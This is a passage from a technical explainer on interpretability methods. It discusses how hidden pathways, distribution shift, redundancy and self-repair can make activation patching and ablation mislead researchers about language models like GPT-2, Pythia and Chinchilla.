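Divergence is *pernicious* when it undermines the claim. This typically happens through a *hidden pathway*, which is a unit, direction or larger group of components that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. In the network with two copies, the ReLU term is a hidden pathway.

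Whether a particular divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In slides on their work, Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found "a" computational pathway that does something from claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. A hidden pathway can support the weaker claim, because the network can compute the result that way, but it can't support the claim that the network does so on ordinary inputs. Even the change by $(1,1)$ above is harmless only for claims about the layer's output, because it changes the individual products of weights and inputs, and those changes cancel only when the products are summed.

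### A flipped answer through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a patch gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. An activation $h$ with four numbers feeds three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1&=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\
u_2&=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\
u_3&=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "class A" if the score $u_1+u_2+u_3$ is positive and "class B" if it is zero. Each class has two natural activations, which average to $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ for class A and $(0,0,1,0.5)$ for class B. The mean-difference patch from B to A therefore adds $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$.

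| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,0,1,0)$ after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(0,0,1,1)$ after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer from B to A for both B activations. For $(0,0,1,0)$, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural activations, so that change is no evidence about how the network recognises class A. A researcher who looked only at the answers would still count both changes as successes.

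To confirm that divergence caused the flip, Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, and the flip disappeared. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the class average, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, which the network scores as 0 and classifies as B. The flip would therefore also disappear for $(0,0,1,1)$, where $u_3$ played no part. The unit values are better evidence for a hidden pathway.

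### Effects that appear only in other contexts

An intervention can also do damage that the tested inputs do not reveal. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*, and they demonstrate it by giving the same network a third answer, C, and a number $c$ that represents the context. The scores are now

$$y_A=u_1+u_2+0.5u_3,\qquad y_B=0.25,\qquad y_C=u_3+c-1.$$

The network picks the answer with the highest score, and a tie between A and B goes to A.

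After the patch, $(0,0,1,0)$ has $u_3=0.5$ and zeros elsewhere. This makes $y_A=0.25$, $y_B=0.25$ and $y_C=c-0.5$. The network answers A, as intended, if $c$ is below 0.75, and C if $c$ is above 0.75. On natural activations $u_3$ is zero, so the network answers C only if $c$ is above 1.25. With $c=1$, the network correctly sorts all four natural activations into A and B but answers C for the patched one.

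A researcher who ran the experiment only with $c=0$ would see a clean switch from B to A. Similarly, an ablation that leaves the output unchanged on the tested prompts may still change it on others. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moved the activations in directions that later layers use, and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

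### Signals that normally cancel

Hidden pathways need not involve a silent unit. Two signals can both vary with the input and always cancel. Grant and colleagues give the example

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4,$$

where $h_1=h_2$ on every natural input and the answer is the sign of $y$. The activation $(1,1,1,1)$ gives $y=1$, and $(3,3,-1,-1)$ gives $y=-1$. Only $h_3$ and $h_4$ account for the difference. Yet copying $h_2=3$ into the first activation gives $(1,3,1,1)$ and $y=-1$, exactly the output of the input that supplied the number.

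No constant replacement avoids the error in this case. If these are the only two inputs, setting $h_2$ to any constant $k$ makes the output $2-k$ for both, so the output no longer distinguishes them. Mean and optimal ablation would therefore both make the answer appear to depend on $h_2$, and a probe on $h_2$ would separate the two inputs perfectly. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together with equal values would show that the pair contributes nothing.

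Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation between individual numbers is unlikely in trained networks. But similar cancellation can arise between directions, which has led to a dispute about how to interpret real language models.

### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, consider a network that copies a number. From the input $x$ it computes the hidden activation $h=(x,0,x)$, and it multiplies this by the output weights $(0,2,1)$:

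$$y=0\cdot x+2\cdot0+1\cdot x=x.$$

The three hidden numbers have different roles:

- $h_1$ is *causally disconnected*. It varies with the input, but its output weight is zero.
- $h_2$ is *dormant*. It could change the output, but it is zero on every input.
- $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Now patch the activation along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ and leaves out $h_3$. To patch along a direction, a researcher replaces only the activation's coordinate in that direction, here $v\cdot h$, with its value on a source input $x'$:

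$$h^{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v=\left(\frac{x+x'}2,\ \frac{x'-x}2,\ x\right).$$

The new output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2}+x=x'$. For example, if $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the hidden activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5.

The network now behaves as if its input had been $x'$, although $h_3$ still holds its old value. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for both inputs. But the patch along $v$ measures a difference that appears mainly in $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$, making $h_2$ nonzero for the first time.

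Ablating the direction $v$ is misleading in the same way. Setting the coordinate along $v$ to zero is the same as patching with $x'=0$, so the output becomes 0 for every input. A linear probe can recover $x$ perfectly from $h_1$ alone, or from the coordinate along $v$, which is $x/\sqrt2$. The probe, the patch and the ablation all identify a direction that does not include the number that carries $x$ to the output.

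### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, in which the correct answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. *Name mover* heads in later layers use this information to attend to the correct name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

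The team used DAS to look for a direction that carries this position, once among the 3,072 hidden activations of that MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix maps the 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect its output. The team could therefore split the MLP direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and patch along each separately. They split the residual-stream direction similarly, according to what the name mover heads use.

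The first column of figures shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. The preference is the difference in raw scores between the two names. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
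| MLP direction, used part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, used part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual direction, ignored part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A single direction in the MLP appears to account for almost half of the preference, but replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero also eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the toy network. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, still has its effect after the same removal, and replacing the whole residual stream has a similar effect.

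The team then repeated the search in an MLP with random weights of a similar size, and found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. Random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so a successful patch in the real MLP is poor evidence that the MLP computes the names' position.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) expect misleading patching directions in any unused MLP that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP takes the stream as its input, so its hidden activations vary with the communicated property, and a linear probe can usually read the property there even though the model doesn't use the layer for the task. Much of this variation lies in directions that the output matrix ignores. But the matrix can also produce almost any vector in the stream, so some normally dormant hidden direction would write the signal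 that the later component responds to. Patching along a combination of the two kinds of direction can therefore change the model's output, which makes the layer look as if it plays a part in the task.

The 2023 version includes a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but patching the whole MLP activation hardly changed the probability of Rome relative to Paris. Makelov and colleagues also show that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This may explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it, and it means that a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the fact.

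### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLPs, but they see it as a "simple fact about the geometry of representations". Natural activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for them not to vary in directions that do not affect the next layer. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a component that does not affect the next layer.

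They argue that the test for illusions would also reject the right answer in the toy network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ isolates $h_3$, the number that carries $x$. It splits into an ignored part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a used part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, patching along the full direction gives 5, but patching along the used part alone gives only 1.8, so $h_3$ appears to fail the test.

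That result depends on the length of the vector. The used part is shorter than 1, which shrinks the patch. When the used part is scaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the suspect direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because in a network with only one output, the used part of every direction points the same way. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the used parts of two directions can point different ways.

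The toy network may not have a single correct description. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that if its coordinates are rotated, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ becomes the direction that carries $x$, while one of the other two new coordinates is disconnected and the other is dormant. The original and rotated descriptions predict the same output for every input. Wu and colleagues compare this to the formula $x-x+x$, in which either positive $x$ could count as the one that reaches the output.

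Makelov and colleagues reply that the boundaries between components in a real transformer are meaningful. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the numbers inside an MLP with those in the residual stream, even though heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. They find it less plausible that the MLP contains two real signals about name position that cancel, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and random weights produce the effect too.

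Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The patch along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removes, can be large when the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference. But GPT-2 starts from a much stronger preference. Its average score difference was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one component, since several heads supply the position.

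Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a new direction to each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so it may have captured nothing more general than "give the other answer". In the 2024 version of their paper, which Geiger co-authored, they acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting does not explain the IOI result, because that test used new names, places and sentence patterns.

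The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with about 4% for a direction in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The groups disagree about whether an effect that appears only under intervention reveals latent structure worth studying. Such an effect is misleading evidence about how GPT-2 completes ordinary prompts.

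Optimised searches such as DAS seem especially likely to produce such misleading results, because they select for any direction that produces the intended output. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models and found that 81–100% of DAS's successes on a gender task worked mainly through those pathways.

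## Can harmful distribution shift be detected or prevented?

The obvious check is to measure how far an altered activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score a language model's answers, does this automatically. It records the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's natural activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the altered activation $a$,

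$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

in which a step counts for more if natural activations vary little in that direction. The library flags any activation with $D>2$. If the patch also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference, it labels the shift pernicious, meaning that it undermines the researcher's claim.

Both parts of this rule have problems. For natural activations with $d$ entries, the average squared distance from the mean is exactly $d$, so a typical natural activation with 768 entries is about 28 from the mean, and by this formula the library would flag it too. Patching an important component should also produce a large effect.

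A better threshold would not help much, because even a large shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, while a very small one can be harmful. For example, suppose $x$ never exceeds 1 on natural inputs and a later unit computes $1000\,\text{ReLU}(x-1.01)$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.02 changes that unit's output from 0 to 10. Liu and Chen tested three distance measures on a small artificial classifier with hidden units. At the threshold that caught 90% of the harmful interventions, the measures also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless shifts.

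### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary language model work through hidden pathways, so a detector's results can't be checked against the truth. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

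Each intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and one token. At a later layer, Liu and Chen planted units that compute

$$\text{ReLU}(u\cdot\tilde x-b),\qquad b=\max_{x\in\mathcal D}(u\cdot\tilde x)+\delta,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the input of that layer's MLP at the last token, $u$ is a fixed direction, $\mathcal D$ is the set of benchmark prompts and $\delta$ is a small positive margin. Since $b$ is above the highest value that $u\cdot\tilde x$ reaches on any of these prompts, the unit outputs zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u\cdot\tilde x$ above $b$ activates the unit, which then influences the answer.

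Every setup had 24 such units. For half of them, $u$ was a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, so that an intervention could activate the unit by overshooting. For the other half, $u$ was a direction in which natural activations hardly vary.

The pathways belonged to four families:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write straight to the output scores.
- *Hijack* pathways push one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
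- *Distributed* pathways spread the push over 64 such neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each neuron to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then compared each intervention's result when the pathways were on with its result when they were off. An intervention succeeds if it produces the intended answer, for instance "she" instead of "he". If the success disappears when the pathways are off, they label it a wrong-mechanism success. They tested about 1.4 million interventions in 928 setups, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and directions found by the optimised search DAS.

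### Distance gives the wrong ranking

The metric for each detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score genuine successes higher.

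One measure was the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural activation. Another, local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface to the 30 nearest natural activations and measures how far the altered activation is from that surface. On the gender task, both measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62 on any task.

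Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often takes a larger push. This is partly because they made the planted pathways strong and aimed many of them at an answer. Reversing the score wouldn't give a usable detector either, because the distances performed close to chance on the "is"/"are" task in the two Pythia models.

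Distance was more useful for identifying interventions, successful or not, in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. Local-PCA distance identified these with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. Distance can therefore give some warning that a hidden pathway was active, but a short distance is not a reason to trust a successful intervention.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a check that also uses the output. It isolates the part of the altered activation that departs from nearby natural ones and adds that part to natural activations from other prompts. If any output changes by more than a set tolerance, the check classifies the shift as harmful. On Liu and Chen's artificial classifier, it flagged only 4% of the harmless shifts. In the language models, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. The check tests whether the shift can change the outputs for other prompts, not whether the original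 prompt's output depended on it.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer.
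3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

If $\text{LD}$ is the difference between the raw scores of the two answers after the intervention, and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ is the same difference with the neurons clamped, then

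$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD}-\text{LD}_\Pi)\right)}{\text{median}_{x\in\mathcal D}\,|\text{LD}(x)|}.$$

For example, if clamping reduces the difference from 4 to 1 and the median difference on natural prompts is 3, HPC is 1. This means out-of-range activity contributed as much to the difference under the intervention as the entire difference on a typical natural prompt. A shift that has no effect on later layers gives an HPC of zero, however large it is.

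The three-unit network from the previous section shows why this helps. Clamping sets the normally inactive $u_3$ back to zero, so the patched $(0,0,1,0)$ returns to class B. It leaves the patched $(0,0,1,1)$ in class A because that score came from a natural value of $u_1$. Projection onto the natural activations, however, would reverse both answers.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each pathway family over the four models and two tasks.

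| Pathway family | Local-PCA distance | Check by Grant and colleagues | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.64–0.86 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.23–0.59 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping worked well for silent, hijack and distributed pathways, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check, because these pathways push individual neurons out of range and clamping corrects that. For a silent pathway, clamping is almost the same operation as the switch that defines the label.

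The in-range pathways are the harder test. On the three larger models, clamping reached an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 because every neuron was already within its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried first projecting each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, which can correct an unnatural combination of neuron values. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is"/"are" task. On the gender task, it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

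These figures are averages, and results for a single setup can be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup with the same code on another graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways and measured the share of successful interventions that had an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

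A further test barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the few directions in which natural activations vary most, so it should have found little. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of these high-variance directions excluded, the restricted search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, which suggests that the genuine signal is spread over more directions than the search excluded.

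In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on the "is"/"are" task had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 when the search excluded one high-variance direction, and 47 of 155 when it excluded four). The share was 12% to 14% on the gender task and zero on indirect object identification. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the final token. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and compensation by later layers can distort the clamped result.

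Liu and Chen checked what the test can miss by applying the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The test caught 80% to 94% of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on neurons outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values. The test also doesn't cover pathways through attention heads or other token positions, and in the two largest models it covered only every second MLP layer.

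### Using replacement values that occur naturally

A researcher can also try to prevent the problem by choosing a more natural replacement for the ablated activation. In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) describe a way to test an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. To test whether a component is irrelevant, they prefer resample ablation to zero or mean ablation, for three reasons.

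The first problem is that zero or mean ablation may set a component to a value it never produces. Resampling uses a value the component does produce, but that value can still form a combination with other activations that never occurs normally, as in the network with two copies of $x$.

Replacing a component with a constant can also have arbitrary effects on measured performance. Suppose a network predicts a number and happens to predict higher values when an irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful if the network usually guesses too high, and harmful if it usually guesses too low.

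*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar case in which zero ablation made the result look better than it was. Setting everything outside a proposed circuit to zero preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases, compared with 3% under resampling. Zeroing also removed components that lower the predicted word's score, so that word could score higher than in the intact model. When the circuit itself was removed instead, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven percentage points of one another.

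Chan and colleagues' third reason is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. They imagine a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It normally uses components M1 and M2, but when M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 activates M3, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 does not activate M3, and performance drops. They admit the example is somewhat unrealistic, but it shows how a hidden pathway can make an important component look unimportant, as well as the reverse.

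These arguments support resampling as a strict test of irrelevance, since replacing the value of an irrelevant component with any other value it naturally takes should make no difference. But resampling is not a good measure of how much the network needs a component, because the damage includes the effect of false information, which optimal ablation is designed to minimise. The test is also hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have unusually simple circuits, reports that circuits passed it much less easily than a mean-ablation test. The study used mean ablation and left the stricter standard to future work.

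A researcher who resamples several components can take their new values from one other example or from a separate example for each component. Sampling the values together preserves their natural combinations, while sampling them separately tests the more specific claim that each component is irrelevant on its own. Chan and colleagues' default is a compromise in which irrelevant inputs to the same later component come from one example, while irrelevant inputs to different components can come from different examples. They decided against sampling everything separately, partly because the division of a network into parts is somewhat arbitrary, and a different division would give a different test.

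### Keeping learned interventions close to natural activations

Researchers can also add a penalty for unnatural activations to the quantity that DAS minimises. Grant and colleagues use the *counterfactual-latent loss*. Suppose an intervention should produce an activation that represents "plural" and "past tense". They average natural activations that have both properties to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the altered activation $\hat h$ for differing from it in position or direction:

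$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

The full objective is $\epsilon\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}+\mathcal L_{\text{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small $\epsilon$ brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate of the interventions.

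They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions that carry the chosen properties, using a small classifier of artificial data. Training with this loss alone instead of the usual DAS loss reduced the earth mover's distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The success rate stayed above 99%.

Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes outside their training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in their success rate on those classes ($R^2=0.73$). However, the runs used three different training objectives, so the objective may account for some of this relationship.

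Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways and "only reduces the risk surface". Liu and Chen's results support this, since the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closest to natural activations. To use the penalty, researchers must also know which properties the altered activation should represent.

Liu and Chen tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers instead of at the point of intervention. In GPT-2 on the gender task, with silent, hijack or distributed pathways planted, 98.5% to 100% of ordinary DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. The penalty cut this share to under 5% and lowered the overall success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes used planted pathways even with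 the penalty.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, correct activations after they have been altered. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from the residual stream. Their method adds noise to an altered activation and then removes the noise step by step, which moves the activation back towards natural ones. They used this for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what a model writes. With the correction, the model wrote more fluently at the same steering strength.

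Such a correction could undo an ablation. In the "is"/"are" network, ablating $h_1$ turns $(1,1,5)$ into $(0,1,5)$. The nearest natural activation is $(1,1,5)$, so moving the result back there would restore the deleted information from its copy, $h_2$. When two components always carry the same information, removing it from only one of them always produces an unnatural activation.

### How far this carries over to plain ablation

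None of Liu and Chen's interventions is a zero, mean or resample ablation of a single component. Their labels also depend on whether an intervention produced an intended answer, and ablations usually have no intended answer. A researcher could still use the clamping step by ablating a component, holding later neurons within their natural ranges, and measuring how much of the damage disappears. Nobody seems to have validated this version, and like the original, it would probably miss unnatural combinations of values that are each within range.

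Nobody appears to have built a comparable benchmark for plain ablation either. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers with known circuits and fairly realistic weights, but it is meant for scoring methods that search for circuits. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of head ablation, concludes that the field has no principled way to tell when distribution shift invalidates a result.

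Kousar and Zia (2026) come closest to a validity test in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation changes a block's output $x$ by $\Delta=\bar x-x$, where $\bar x$ is the average output. For comparison, they shuffle the entries of $\Delta$ and add the result to $x$ instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters the network at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If both changes do equal damage, the ablation score mainly reflects how sensitive the network is to changes at that point.

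In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, the most damaging single ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, while shuffled changes to the same block lowered it by 1.29 points on average. Over all 12 blocks, the average difference in damage between real and shuffled ablations was close to zero. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the comparison can detect effects of a block's content.

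The test cannot validate an ablation by itself, because there are no known right answers to check it against and the shuffled change can also be unnatural. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling lowered performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Even if the real ablation did more damage than shuffling, that would not rule out a hidden pathway, because such a pathway may respond specifically to the real change and not to a shuffled one.

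The pattern persisted in MambaVision under resampling. The blocks ranked almost exactly as they did under mean ablation, and resampling did significantly more damage in seven of the 12. Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage to the size of the change. If an activation has variance $\sigma^2$, its squared distance averages $\sigma^2$ from the mean but $2\sigma^2$ from another independent activation. Resampling therefore moves the activation about $\sqrt2$ times as far, even though the replacement is natural.

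A different check is whether a component's effect stays the same when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure this with four runs. If $y(A,B)$ is the output with components $A$ and $B$ at their original values, and primes mark replacements, they compute

$$\left[y(A',B')-y(A',B)\right]-\left[y(A,B')-y(A,B)\right].$$

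This is zero if replacing $B$ has the same effect whether or not $A$ has changed. The network with two copies of $x$ is far from meeting this condition. When both copies are $+1$, changing $a$ to $-1$ lowers the output by 3, but when $b$ is already $-1$, the same change raises the output by 3.

Kadu and colleagues replaced the output of a name mover head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, then repeated the replacement after changing an earlier head that influences the name mover. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The method replaces a head's whole output, so researchers can use it directly with resample ablation, one pair of components at a time.

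## Why does removing an important component sometimes change little?

Distribution shift can make an unused component look important. Ablation also often misses components that the network relies on, because removing them hardly changes the output. One cause is *redundancy*, in which two components carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. The other is *self-repair*, in which later components change their output after the ablation and offset part of its effect.

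### Two copies and a backup

Let $x$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and let the sign of $y$ be a network's answer. Two small networks both compute $a=x$ and then $y=a+b$, where $b=x$ in the redundant network and $b=x-a$ in the self-repairing one. Mean ablation replaces either $a$ or $b$ with 0.

| Ablated | Redundant network | Self-repairing network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $y=2x$ | $y=x$ |
| $a$ | $y=x$ | $y=x$ |
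| $b$ | $y=x$ | $y=x$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $y=0$ | $y=0$ |

The answer is right in every row but the last. A researcher who removes $a$ and $b$ one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

In the redundant network, $b$ outputs $x$ whether or not $a$ is intact. In the self-repairing network, $b$ outputs 0 on every ordinary input and $x$ only when $a$ is ablated, so a linear probe can't recover $x$ from $b$ in the intact network. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can ablate $a$ while holding $b$ at the value it had in the intact network. The redundant network still answers correctly, but the self-repairing one outputs 0.

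Ablating components in pairs would expose both cases, but GPT-2 small alone has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Some backups may become visible only when three or more components are removed.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while checking their circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The circuit's three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. When the team replaced these heads' activations with averages over prompts that had the same sentence patterns but unrelated names, the difference in raw scores between the two names in the original prompt fell by only 5%.

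They then searched again for heads that directly affect the output and labelled the eight with the strongest effects as *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

A circuit without these backups can match the intact model's performance and still fail to predict what the model does after an ablation. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But with an optimised search, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 87% of the model's original score difference.

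Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from training with dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not necessary. They found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout.

Their experiment compares two measures of importance. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of a word, with every other component held at its normal value. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate this by multiplying the component's output by the weights that turn the stream into word scores. The *total effect* is the change in the score after an ablation, when later components can change in response. In most layers of Chinchilla, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also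 break later computations.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts from the dataset, and recorded the direct effect of every later layer. Two kinds of change offset the loss. In some examples, ablating one attention layer roughly coincided with a jump in the direct effect of another a few layers later, which the team called the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, also lowered it less after the ablation.

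In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs whose opposing effect shrank.

### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

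$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

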